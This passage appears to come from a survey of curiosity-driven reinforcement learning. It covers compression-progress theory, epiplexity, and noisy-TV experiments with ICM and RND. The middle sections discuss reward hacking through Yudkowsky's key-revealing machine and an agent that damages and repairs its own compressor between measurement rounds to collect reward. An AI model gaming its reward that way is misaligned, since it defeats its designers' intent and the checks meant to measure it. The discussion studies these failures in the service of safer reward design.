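Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as expected future compression progress because compression progress is harder to anticipate than information gain. An agent that generates its own data or tasks cannot feasibly train on all of them to find out which ones help.

One option is to train a second model to predict progress, but they give three reasons why this is difficult. The right answer keeps changing as the agent learns. Measuring how much progress each training example brought may require a full round of learning. And when a model learns from many pieces of data at once, it is hard to tell which helped. They therefore ask how much an observer could infer from the record of its past progress alone.

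Let $x$ be the agent's compressed history followed by the new object, and let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $r$ steps. A shorter program may therefore exploit a pattern in the object or a connection between the object and something the agent already knew. As the time limit $r$ rises, the curve of $K^r(x)$ stays flat or drops, and each drop is a breakthrough. The observer has seen the curve up to some limit and wants to know whether it will drop again.

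The proofs use a related curve, which shows the length of the best total description as the observer allows more complex models. Suppose the last breakthrough came from a model of $m$ bits and brought the total description to $k$ bits, and the observer has since tried models of up to $t$ bits without another breakthrough. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the gap $t - m$ the stagnation length.

Their central result, that each further bit without a breakthrough roughly halves the chance of another, comes from counting. If the $m$-bit model has captured all the structure in the data, the other $k - m$ bits are random, and about $2^{k-m}$ different strings fit that description. If a model of $t$ bits or more would shorten the description further, fewer than $k - t$ bits are left for randomness, so only about $2^{k-t}$ strings fit. When all these strings are equally likely, the chance of another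 breakthrough is therefore about

$$\frac{2^{k-t}}{2^{k-m}} = 2^{-(t-m)}.$$

Ten bits of stagnation reduce the probability by a factor of about a thousand. The formula omits a factor that can grow as a power of the data's length, so it is informative only when the stagnation length is much larger than the logarithm of the data's length.

The answer also depends on the prior, the observer's assumption about what data the world is likely to contain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors, shown here with $s$ for the stagnation length $t-m$ and $d$ for the remaining gap $k-t$.

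| Prior | Data it makes likely | Chance of another breakthrough | Expected saving if one comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Short strings | About $2^{-s}$ | About 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | Strings with short programs | About $d$ times higher | About $d/2$ bits |
| Speed | Strings with short, fast programs | Almost zero | About $d/2$ bits |

With a gap of 100 bits, an observer who assumes the algorithmic prior should expect nearly 2,500 times as much further progress as one who has seen the same record but assumes the length prior. *Position*, an earlier version of the work by Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), says the value of past progress as a guide is "highly sensitive to the underlying distribution of objects."

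Stagnation here is measured in bits of model complexity, and converting it to running time requires the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use it because it makes the results independent of any particular computer, but it also means that an agent cannot use the theorem to decide how many hours to spend on a problem before giving up.

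To see whether the pattern survives at realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain length on three simple systems, each stopping after 100,000 steps at most:

- In 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a word and add others to the end, they ran about 120 million programs.
- In Rule 110, where each cell in a row turns on or off depending on itself and its two neighbors, they ran about 34 million programs on a ring of 512 cells.
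- In Brainfuck, a tiny programming language, they ran about 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 instructions.

When several programs produced the same output, the researchers could see how much a longer running time shortened the description. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the time since the last progress grew. The speed prior gave less pessimistic estimates than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. The tests cover an enormous number of programs, but the programs are all tiny, and none involves a learning algorithm.

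Herrmann and Schmidhuber also doubt that their priors describe every world worth exploring. In biology or the study of weather, each discovery tends to uncover new puzzles, so a long record of success should predict future success better than these priors allow. They do not yet know how to define a prior that favors such worlds. An agent may also expect more from something because it looks like physics or a mathematical proof, which they treat as adopting a more specialized prior.

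### Structure that a limited learner can find

An observer with unlimited time would find encrypted text as simple as the program and key that produced it. A real observer would see only noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of structure that takes this difference into account. They consider only programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit $T$, and choose the program $P^*$ that minimizes the expected description length,

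$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The length of the chosen program, $|P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity") of the data. The second term, evaluated for $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to an observer with that much time. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign equal probability to all sequences. A simple repeating pattern has little of either.

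Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographic random number generator behaves almost exactly like coin flips under this measure, for an observer whose computing time grows no faster than a power of the data's length. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is low, because a short program and a short random seed generate all of it. They also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as modern cryptography assumes. But the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth in the size of the data, far slower than they observe in some natural data, and it does not identify any particular data with this property.

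A practical way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network and add up how far its loss, the number of bits it needs for each new piece of data, exceeds its final level. Suppose a model needs an average of 3.2 bits per word while it trains on a million words, but only 3 bits by the end. The estimate is then 200,000 bits. An agent rewarded for compression progress on those words would earn roughly the same total if the reward ignored the size of the model. A more rigorous method compares two networks, one of which learns from data that the other generates, and it usually ranks datasets in a similar order.

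Epiplexity is a property of data and a time limit, so unlike Schmidhuber's interestingness, it does not fall when a particular agent learns the data. Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, which measures the structure that remains for an observer who already has a given model. This is closer to what a curious agent would need, but high epiplexity still does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

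Limited computation also weakens Orseau's argument that a knowledge-seeking agent cannot fool itself. He reasoned that the agent already knows anything it could put into its own observations, but an agent with limited computation can start a simple program without being able to foresee the results. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of board games and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. An observer with unlimited time could derive the same skill from the rules, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. But a limited agent can learn a great deal from data it generates itself, so a reward for learning would not by itself favor the outside world over a simulation.

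### What the proofs assume

In most of these theorems, "optimal" means optimal for the agent's own reward given its prior. An agent with a poor prior can plan perfectly and still explore badly, like the one that gave up on the alternating coin. Practical agents are further from the ideal, since a neural network does not keep track of every program that might explain its observations. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think it reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated learner will stay close to their theoretical curves, but they do not prove it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a real agent rewarded for learning stops watching a noisy television.

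The proofs also give no reason to value information, just as a proof of perfect play in chess is no reason to play chess.

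## Thought experiments about maximizing compression progress

In Schmidhuber's theory, the agent is rewarded for compression progress and has to work out which actions bring the most of it. He expected an agent with this drive to do things like science and art. Others have imagined an agent that is extremely good at earning the reward, and asked whether it would find an easier way to earn it.

### The exchange at the Singularity Summit

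In October 2009, Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference on the future of AI. Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* reports that more than 800 people attended. One attendee, writing for Discover, found the talk very funny and probably the best of the conference. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed gains in the compression of sensory data as the best and most moral goal for an AI. This proposal goes well beyond his 2008 paper.

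In the question period, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of advanced AI, replied that an AI with this goal would ignore art and science and build objects that choose secret keys at random, use them to encrypt long runs of 1s or 0s, and then reveal the keys. Yudkowsky (2016) retold the story in the lecture *AI Alignment*, and it appears again in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both accounts give Yudkowsky's side, and neither reports Schmidhuber's answer.

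The supplement describes the AI's goal as finding simple explanations for everything it has seen, which is slightly different from compression progress. An agent whose only goal was a history with a short description could achieve it by sitting in a dark room. Yudkowsky's machine exploits a reward for making the description *shorter*, which requires data whose description starts out long.

### What the machine pays

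A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random number, the seed, into a long stream of 0s and 1s that looks random. To encrypt a run of 1s, the machine flips each digit where the generator's stream has a 1. The result also looks random, but anyone with the seed can rerun the generator and recover the original 1s.

Suppose the machine picks a 128-bit seed, prints 8 billion encrypted bits (one gigabyte) and then shows the seed. Until the agent sees the seed, it cannot compress the stream. Afterwards it can replace the stream with the seed and a copy of the generator's program, which together might take 10,000 bits. The agent receives the difference, nearly 8 billion bits, as reward.

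The Hutter Prize text, a gigabyte of Wikipedia, is the same size. Delétang and colleagues compressed it to 8.9% of its original size with Llama 2, saving about 7.3 billion bits if we ignore the size of the model. So on a single gigabyte, the machine saves only about a tenth more bits than Llama 2 saves on Wikipedia.

The difference is much larger on the second gigabyte. An agent that has learned to compress encyclopedia articles that well needs only about 0.7 billion bits for the next gigabyte of them, so it can save at most 0.7 billion more. On the machine's next gigabyte, the agent can again save almost 8 billion bits. A computer can also print that gigabyte in seconds, whereas people spent years writing the encyclopedia.

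Hardly anything could give the agent more reward than this machine. The total reward can't exceed the number of bits the agent used to store the data when it arrived, and a sensible compressor never uses much more than one bit for each bit received. With the machine's output, the agent gets all but 128 of those bits as reward. At the rate Schmidhuber estimated for human senses, about 100,000 bits a second, a gigabyte would take 22 hours to watch, and the agent would earn nearly 100,000 bits of reward per second on average. If it wants the reward sooner, it can have the machine print a megabyte at a time, which takes 80 seconds to watch and still earns nearly one bit of reward for each bit received. Science could match this only if new observations kept looking completely random at first and then kept turning out to follow from a very short description.

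### Why understanding the machine does not help

After the first reveal, the agent knows the generator's program and does not have to learn it again. A curious agent usually loses interest once it has learned a program, because it can then predict what the program will produce, just as someone who understands pendulums can predict how a new one will swing.

But the machine's next stream comes from a new seed, one of $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) possible seeds. A computer that tried a billion billion seeds every second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Even if the agent knows exactly how the machine works, that the stream has a short description, and when the machine will reveal the seed, its best forecast for each digit is still even odds. The stream therefore still takes 8 billion bits to store until the machine reveals the seed.

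The seed must be hidden from the agent. If the agent chose the seed and remembered it, it could predict the stream from the start and would make no compression progress. Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem because the external objects generate the secrets.

An observer with unlimited computing time could find the seed from the first few hundred digits, and would learn only 128 bits from the entire gigabyte. The agent gets the other 8 billion bits of reward only because its computing time is limited. Even an observer with unlimited computing time would find no pattern in television static.

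Better judgment about where to look for progress does not help either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that an agent could learn to recognize types of data and expect progress to plateau early on very noisy strings. But the agent would be right to expect a large saving from the machine. Their rule of thumb, to return to whatever yielded progress most recently, would send the agent back to the machine after every reveal.

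Arbital uses the term "unforeseen maximum" for an option that satisfies an AI's goal better than any the programmer considered. The programmer thinks of a few ways to satisfy the goal, sees that the best of them is pleasant, and concludes that the AI would do the pleasant thing. But the AI searches a larger set of options and finds one that scores higher. The article suggests that people miss these options because they naturally search for plans that they would like.

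It also warns that if the programmer forbids the bad option, the agent's next best option is often very similar. If encryption were banned, for example, the agent could still watch a simulated gas and learn the particles' starting positions only afterwards.

### When running time has a price

Moshe Looks, a researcher at Google, analyzed a similar machine in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), crediting the thought experiment to Steve Rayhawk. A generator expands a seed of $n$ bits into a stream of $2^n$ bits, and the agent can look up the seed whenever it likes. A 33-bit seed, for example, gives about 8.6 billion bits. The agent's gain from looking up the seed depends on how it counts the running time of its programs.

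Suppose first that running time doesn't matter, only the length of the program. The agent then doesn't need to see the seed. It can store the first digits of the stream with a program that tries every seed until one reproduces those digits, and then prints the rest. With a 128-bit seed, storing 160 digits reduces the chance of a false match to about one in four billion. The agent can therefore describe the stream in about 160 bits before the reveal and 128 bits after it. In Looks's terms, the seed is superfluous, so the objection no longer applies.

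Schmidhuber's other measure, like the speed prior, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. In Rayhawk's version, testing all the seeds against the start of the stream takes about $n \times 2^n$ steps, while printing the stream alone takes about $2^n$. The search therefore makes the program only about $n$ times slower, which adds $\log_2 n$ bits to the measure. With a 33-bit seed, the reveal saves about five bits.

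In Looks's example, the stream is so long that printing it takes nearly as long as trying every seed. The 128-bit machine, however, stops after about $2^{33}$ digits, while the search takes about $2^{135}$ steps, so by the same formula the reveal saves roughly 102 bits, which is tiny for a gigabyte. But if the machine printed just 300 digits before each reveal, it would take even less time, and each reveal would save roughly 127 bits. A logarithmic penalty on time therefore protects the agent less than Looks's example suggests.

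In any case, both of these calculations credit the agent with a search that it could never run. Looks points out that Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power, which cannot try every seed. Such an agent has to store the stream digit by digit until the reveal, and then it gets the full reward. (It would take a longer seed than 33 bits to fool a modern computer, which can try 8.6 billion seeds fairly quickly.)

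### Weighting the data by its importance

Looks's solution is to give different data different weights before the agent earns any reward. Progress on a pseudorandom stream would count for nothing, while progress on the contents of books or on images of faces would count for something. One way to write this is

$$r_{\text{int}} = \sum_i w_i \big[ C(p_{\text{old}}, d_i) - C(p_{\text{new}}, d_i) \big],$$

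where $d_i$ is one kind of data in the agent's history and $w_i$ is its weight. With a weight of zero, the machine pays nothing however many bits it saves.

Looks calls this weighted compression progress and describes it as "somewhat less elegant, but perhaps more practical." It also gives up much of Schmidhuber's original aim, which was to explain why people care about faces, music and mathematics by how compressible they are. Looks thinks that people care about faces and relationships to begin with, and that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience. If so, much of what matters depends on the weights, which compression progress cannot determine.

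Herrmann and Schmidhuber also let the content of data matter, but they treat it as a reason to choose a different prior, which changes how much progress the agent expects. Looks's weights instead change how much progress is worth once the agent makes it. The agent's expectations about the machine are already correct, so only the weights can make the machine unattractive.

The weights would also be hard to apply. If images of faces have a high weight, the agent could have a machine draw millions of artificial faces, with every feature set by a secret seed, and then have it reveal the seed. To exclude those faces, the designer would have to say what makes some faces worth learning about and others not.

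### An agent that damages its own compressor

The agent might also earn reward without new data by damaging its compressor and then repairing it. Suppose each round of damage adds 400,000 bits to the description of its history, and relearning removes them.

Under a signed reward, the loss and the gain cancel, as they did for the agent that forgot and relearned the biased source. If the agent discounts later rewards, its total is slightly below zero because the loss comes first. But if the designer replaces every negative reward with zero, the agent collects 40 million bits of reward over a hundred rounds and ends with the same knowledge it had at the start.

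Schmidhuber suggests the signed formula as the most obvious choice, but his general definition allows any function of the two lengths, including one that cuts off at zero. Even the signed formula protects the agent only if every change to the compressor is measured. His procedure measures the compressor at the start and end of each round of learning, and the next round starts from the same compressor. An agent that could alter its own memory might damage the compressor between rounds. It would then lose no reward for the damage but earn reward for repairing it in the next round.

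Schaul and colleagues say that a measure of interestingness has to account for forgetting, because a boring observation can become interesting again when an imperfect observer forgets the pattern in it. That seems true of people, who happily reread detective stories once they have forgotten who did it. A reward that cannot fall below zero fits this experience better than a signed one, which would penalize the reader for forgetting. However, the reward that cannot fall below zero may also be more dangerous to give to a machine.

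Signed rewards do not stop the agent from earning reward from the key-revealing machine, because each stream is new data and the agent really does end up with a much shorter description of it without having forgotten anything.

### Is the reward to blame?

One reply is that the reward is fine and the mistake is letting the agent control its own inputs. This reply has some merit, because if the designer scored the agent on data it could not choose or influence, as Mittal and Gupta do, building the machine would earn no reward.

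But a curious agent is supposed to control its inputs. Schmidhuber criticizes ordinary unsupervised learning for analyzing data without choosing it, unlike a scientist choosing experiments or a baby choosing toys. If someone else picks the data for the score, that person decides what is worth understanding, which brings back Looks's weights. The agent's senses also work properly, the machine exists, and the compression is correct, so the machine is not an illusion like Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

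Another reply is that no real learner would ever find the machine. This is quite plausible for an agent that learns by trial and error. It would have to build the machine, watch a long stream of noise and wait for the seed before it got any reward, and if it never stumbles on this sequence, it will never learn to repeat it. Training an agent with a reward also does not guarantee that it will *want* as much of the reward as possible. For example, an agent that made its compression progress by doing chemistry might just become fond of chemistry.

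This is less reassuring if the agent can read and plan, because it could then get the idea for the machine from published descriptions instead of trial and error. Arbital adds that an AI in development may have too few options to do anything strange, so the bad option could first appear once the AI becomes more capable. In that case, the designer would learn little about this risk from good behavior in early tests.

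A search without foresight can also find solutions that nobody would choose. If Anyone Builds It describes an experiment from the late 1970s in which Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favored groups with slow population growth. Some of the beetles came to lay fewer eggs, some to mature more slowly, and some to eat larvae. These changes slowed population growth without the restrained eating that one might have hoped for. Evolution is not a curious agent, so the experiment doesn't show how likely an AI is to build the machine.

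Whether anyone finds the machine matters only to the engineering claim. If compression progress is the only thing of value, a world full of these machines would be better than one with art and science, even if nobody builds one.

### People and puzzles

People enjoy secrets too. Many read dozens of detective stories, and a good one hides a simple explanation behind confusing evidence and reveals it at the end. Perhaps the machine offers the same kind of puzzle in a very dull form.

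Schmidhuber could also say that the machine doesn't affect his claim about people. The reward in his theory depends on what a particular observer can compress, and nobody can run a cipher on 8 billion digits in their head. A person who watched the stream and then saw the seed would make no compression progress, so the theory correctly predicts that they would be bored.

A fairer test would use a secret that a person can check. Suppose a friend reads out thirty digits and then reveals that they are the decimals of the square root of 7,243, which you confirm with a calculator. Thirty digits take about 100 bits and a four-digit number about 13, so you have saved roughly 87 bits. The friend then does the same with 5,118, and then with 8,807. Each reveal saves as much as the first, because you still can't predict the digits without knowing the number. The first might be fun, but probably nobody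 would enjoy the tenth. If so, people care about finding a new *kind* of pattern, not just about how many bits they save. An ordinary psychology experiment could test this.

Looks gives a different reason to doubt that people maximize compression progress. The usual discount of $\gamma^t$ keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time, but people and many animals seem to use something closer to $1/(1+t)$. Someone who discounts this way and is offered 6 points on one day or 10 points the next prefers the 10 when both are far off ($10/12$ against $6/11$ from ten days away). When the first day arrives, they take the 6, because it is now worth 6 and the 10 is worth only 5.

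Such a person spoils their own fun, for instance by turning to the last page of a detective story. Looks therefore suggests that people prefer experiences that control the pace for them, even when a perfectly rational agent could get more compression progress from something else. On this account, people could have Schmidhuber's drive and still be bad at maximizing compression progress.

### How far the argument reaches

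One counterexample is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. If the machine yields more compression progress than art and science, an agent that cares only about that and can build it will not choose art and science. We can't conclude that the agent will build the machine, because it might think of something even better. If Anyone Builds It makes the same point, that you can often work out how a superintelligence wouldn't solve a problem, even if you can't work out how it would.

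The argument assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers rely on but nobody has proved. If the agent found a fast way to recover the seed from the stream, it would soon learn to predict that kind of machine, and the reward would stop.

Even if the agent would build these machines, no calculation can show that this would be bad. The supplement calls the result hollow to human sensibilities, and most people would probably agree, but someone who didn't could accept the whole argument and welcome the machines. Someone could also value compression progress for its own sake while thinking that other things matter too. On that view, the machines would be a poor use of the world, but not a worthless one.

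## Experiments in which curious agents get stuck on noise

Yudkowsky's key-revealing machine is hypothetical, but researchers have trained agents in a simulated maze with a noisy television. These agents are far simpler than the ideal ones in the proofs. They earn reward for prediction error, as in Schmidhuber's 1990 system, because it is easy to compute from camera images. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent predicts, hoping to exclude noise.

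### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Suppose an agent watches leaves move in a breeze and is rewarded for its errors in predicting every pixel of the next image. No model will predict exactly how each leaf will move, so the reward never stops, although the leaves make no difference to the agent. Pathak and colleagues want a curious agent to care about things it controls and things that can affect it, such as a car that someone else is driving, and to ignore everything else.

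Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) uses two models. The *inverse model* looks at the images before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. To do so, it first turns each image $s$ into a short list of numbers, the features $\phi(s)$. Moving leaves give no clue to the agent's action, so training gives the network no reason to record them. The *forward model* takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The reward is its error,

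$$r_t^i = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{\phi}$ is the prediction and $\eta$ sets the scale.

This doesn't fully achieve what Pathak and colleagues want. The features keep whatever helps identify the agent's action, so they may leave out an approaching car even though it matters to the agent.

The first test used VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent had up to 2,100 steps to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and the vest was the only source of task reward. When the agent started 270 steps away by the best route, a standard learning algorithm without curiosity failed. It succeeded with ICM and with a version that predicted raw pixels. From 350 steps away, each method got three runs, and only ICM ever succeeded, in two of them. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers,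 no agent reached the vest even from 270 steps away, so the benefit does not come simply from making the agent's behavior more random.

They also compared ICM with VIME, a method that rewards an estimate of information gain. From 270 steps away, VIME averaged 46% and ICM 100%. This gap can't be attributed to the reward alone, because VIME ran with a different learning algorithm and its figures came from another research group.

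In Super Mario Bros., an agent whose only reward was curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, perhaps because an agent that dies early keeps seeing the same small part of the game.

To test ICM against noise, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of every VizDoom image with white noise. ICM still found the vest every time from 270 steps away, while the pixel-predicting version did much worse than it had without the noise. The noise filled the same part of the image wherever the agent went, so the agent could neither seek it out nor avoid it. The test therefore shows that ICM can work with noisy images, but not that it would avoid getting stuck on noise it could choose to watch.

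### Surprise alone in 54 environments

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as a reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received no task reward except in the mazes. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal information about the task. In Breakout, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will score well.

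They compared several ways of turning images into something to predict. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Agents using the inverse model's features collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a randomly initialized, untrained network did so in 70%. A random agent is easy to beat, but the curious agents received no reward for scoring points.

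In Breakout, seeking surprise can produce good play. Each brick knocked out leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore keeps the ball in play and breaks bricks. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. In two-player Pong, with both paddles driven by curiosity, the rallies grew so long that the emulator reached a limit, stopped responding and began cycling randomly through background colors.

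Burda and colleagues suggest that surprise works so well here because people designed the games. A good designer leads the player from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty often scores points too. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random ones, and in ordinary Pong, the agent kept the ball bouncing for longer and longer without winning more points. The results are strong evidence that surprise is a useful reward in video games, but weaker evidence that it is useful in places nobody designed to be interesting.

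### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see agents get stuck on noise in any of the games, so they built an environment where it should happen. They started with a maze of nine rooms, placing the agent in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it earned one point for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

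The experimenters then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. They trained agents with and without the television, using both the inverse model's features and the random ones.

With either kind of feature, the television slowed learning drastically. The task reward stayed low for much longer than in the plain maze, but some agents that trained for long enough eventually reached the goal consistently. The authors conclude that randomness can be a real problem for rewards based on prediction error and that it needs an efficient solution. This result is milder than the thought experiment predicts, and milder than some later retellings, in which the agent changes channels forever. The agents in this maze also had a task reward, which may have eventually drawn some of them away from the television, and agents with only curiosity would have had less reason to leave.

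Schmidhuber made the argument behind the noisy-TV problem in 1991, and by 2007 he was illustrating it with an agent in front of a screen of white noise. The name "noisy-TV problem" dates from 2018, although the large-scale study already describes the problem as "a common thought experiment". Schmidhuber's screen showed static whatever the agent did, whereas the television in the maze changed only when the agent chose to change it.

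### Noise the agent sets off itself

Hou and colleagues call the first kind *state noise* and the second *action-triggered noise*. ICM handles state noise much better than action-triggered noise.

In a thought experiment, an agent has two rooms. At each step it either waits or presses a button, doing each half the time. In the left room, a screen shows one of ten pictures, chosen at random at every step, and pressing the button does nothing. In the right room, a television keeps its picture until the agent presses the button, then shows one of the same ten pictures at random.

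The inverse model predicts whether the agent waited or pressed. In the left room it is right half the time, and the picture doesn't improve its predictions because the picture changes after either action. Training therefore creates no pressure for the features to encode the picture.

In the right room, a model that doesn't use the picture is also right half the time, but one that does is right 95% of the time. The picture changes only when the agent presses, and a press brings up the same picture one time in ten, so the model can guess that the agent pressed if the picture changed and waited if it didn't. This guess is wrong only when the agent pressed and the picture stayed the same, which happens in 5% of all steps. The network computes features from one image at a time, so it can detect a change only if the features record which picture was showing.

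The forward model now has to predict that picture. Suppose the features contain one number for each picture, set to 1 for the picture on display and 0 for the others. After a press, the best prediction is 0.1 for each of the ten. The squared error is then $0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.9$, and with $\eta = 1$ the reward is 0.45. After enough training, the rewards per step are as follows.

| Situation | Predicting the picture directly | Predicting ICM's features |
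|---|---|---|
| Left room, waiting or pressing | 0.45 | 0 |
| Right room, waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Right room, pressing | 0.45 | 0.45 |

ICM removes the lure from the left room and leaves it untouched in the right one. New places pay less as the agent gets to know them, but the button pays 0.45 every time. The agent will leave it only for something that pays more per step, including the walk there. (The zero for the left room also assumes that the network can tell the two screens apart. A real network might learn to record pictures because of the television and then record them on the other screen as well.)

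In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) describe the same mechanism, in which the inverse model moves unpredictability into the learned features instead of removing it. This happens because the inverse model was designed to keep whatever the agent can affect, which includes the television.

Hou and colleagues measured how noise affects exploration in a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an agent drives a car in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. An agent with curiosity based on inverse-model features visited about 91% of them. They then added a control that, when switched on, froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Coverage fell to about 13%, the largest drop among the seven methods they tested. Some loss was likely even if the random numbers did not attract the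 agent, because the car cannot move while it is frozen. But another method that also covered about 91% in the original version covered 61% with the control added, so freezing alone is unlikely to explain the drop to 13%.

### Getting stuck without randomness

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists three reasons besides randomness why prediction error can stay high. The model may have seen too few examples, it may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may fail to find a good solution that the model could represent. Curiosity should respond only to the first, since more exploration can fix it, but an agent rewarded for prediction error is rewarded whatever the cause.

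Blad and colleagues separated hard material from random material in an experiment without a maze. The agent chose which group of images a classifier would train on next, and its reward was the classifier's error. In one condition, they scrambled the labels once and then kept them fixed, so the classifier could in principle memorize them all, but it never did. In the other, they drew new labels each time an image appeared, so up to 75% of the labels in a group were noise.

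In both conditions the agent favored the groups with the highest error. When the labels were noise, the classifier's error over the whole of training on a set of small color photographs was 23% higher than with random choice. When the labels were fixed, it was 1% lower on the photographs and 8% lower on a set of handwritten digits. Favoring hard material did no harm here, where the classifier could keep improving at it, but would be more harmful where the model cannot improve at all.

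An agent can also stall because it no longer encounters anything surprising. In Super Mario Bros., Pathak's agent rarely got past a pit 38% of the way through the first level, because jumping over it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that always falls in never sees the other side, so it gets no signal that there is more to explore.

An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 98 after more training there with curiosity as its only reward. According to Pathak and colleagues, the agent reached a point it could not get past and could already predict everything before it. Its reward dropped almost to zero, and with so little to learn from, its behavior slowly deteriorated. They compare this to boredom. A reward for compression progress might not prevent this, because it can also run out.

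### Lures that nobody planted

Adding a television to an environment can show that a reward fails when the agent can reach a source of noise, but not that agents are likely to encounter one. Cases where agents got stuck in environments that weren't designed to trap them are better evidence of how likely that is.

One case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart. In their paper on random networks, Burda and colleagues used "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers do this so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. But with sticky actions, an agent at the edge of a room can't predict whether one more step will take it into the next room. The two possible images look completely different, so the prediction error stays high. An agent rewarded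 for that error ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Its average score was 400, against 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward. Agents behaved similarly in two other games, Pitfall! and Private Eye.

That agent used random features. An inverse model would probably not have helped, because it is meant to keep information such as which room the agent is in.

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues found another case in DMLab, a set of 3D mazes where the standard actions include firing a gun. Their ICM agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. With no task reward, it explored more at first and then less and less. By the end its coverage score was 72, while the same learning algorithm with no reward of any kind scored 191. An agent rewarded directly for entering new parts of the map scored 796.

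Removing the gun hardly helped. The ICM agent scored 87, compared with 217 for the agent without any reward, and tended to stay close to walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suspect that this is because small movements change the view most near a wall. The textures aren't random, so this looks more like a model failing to predict learnable changes than a true noisy-TV problem.

Blad and colleagues found an even simpler distraction in MiniGrid, where an agent walks through a chain of rooms and sees only a small area in front of it. Turning reveals areas that were out of sight, which a model that works only from the current view cannot predict. An inverse model can also easily recognize a turn, as long as the features keep the layout of the room. ICM therefore keeps rewarding the agent for turning on the spot. In a chain of six rooms, the ICM agent spent the great majority of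 its steps turning and did hardly better than an agent without curiosity. When the researchers kept ICM's features but replaced prediction error with a different score, the agent solved the task, so the features alone did not cause the failure.

The world doesn't have to be random here. A model that remembered the room could predict much of what the agent would see after turning, so the views are noise only for a model without that memory.

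Nobody has measured how common such lures are. The large-scale study reported none in 48 Atari games, but it judged agents mostly by their scores, and an agent that does worse than random could be stuck on something. Most reports of unplanted lures come from researchers who were presenting a rival to prediction error and had a reason to show prediction error failing. Savinov and colleagues, however, say they used the standard set of actions and did not search for one that would break ICM.

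With each lure that nobody had planted, the agent could easily repeat an action that changed its view in a way its model could not predict. Moving robots with cameras can usually do the same by turning their heads.

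## Experiments with rewards that filter out noise

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting reward from noise indefinitely by turning its head or pressing a button. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that filter out noise but still take little compute. The best-known date from 2018 to 2022. Comparisons from 2025 suggest that some of them resist noise less well than their inventors' own tests implied.

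### Predicting the present instead of the future

Random Network Distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two neural networks that both receive the agent's latest image. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, so it turns each image into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor $\hat{f}$ learns to reproduce those numbers from the images the agent has seen so far. The reward is its error,

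$$r_t^i = \left\lVert \hat{f}(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2.$$

The numbers have no meaning in themselves, but a network is usually more accurate on images like the ones it trained on, so a large error suggests that the image is new to the agent.

Random events should not matter in RND, because its predictor computes its output after the agent has seen the result. With the ten-picture television, ICM rewards every press of the button. RND's predictor only has to learn ten outputs, after which pressing the button earns no reward.

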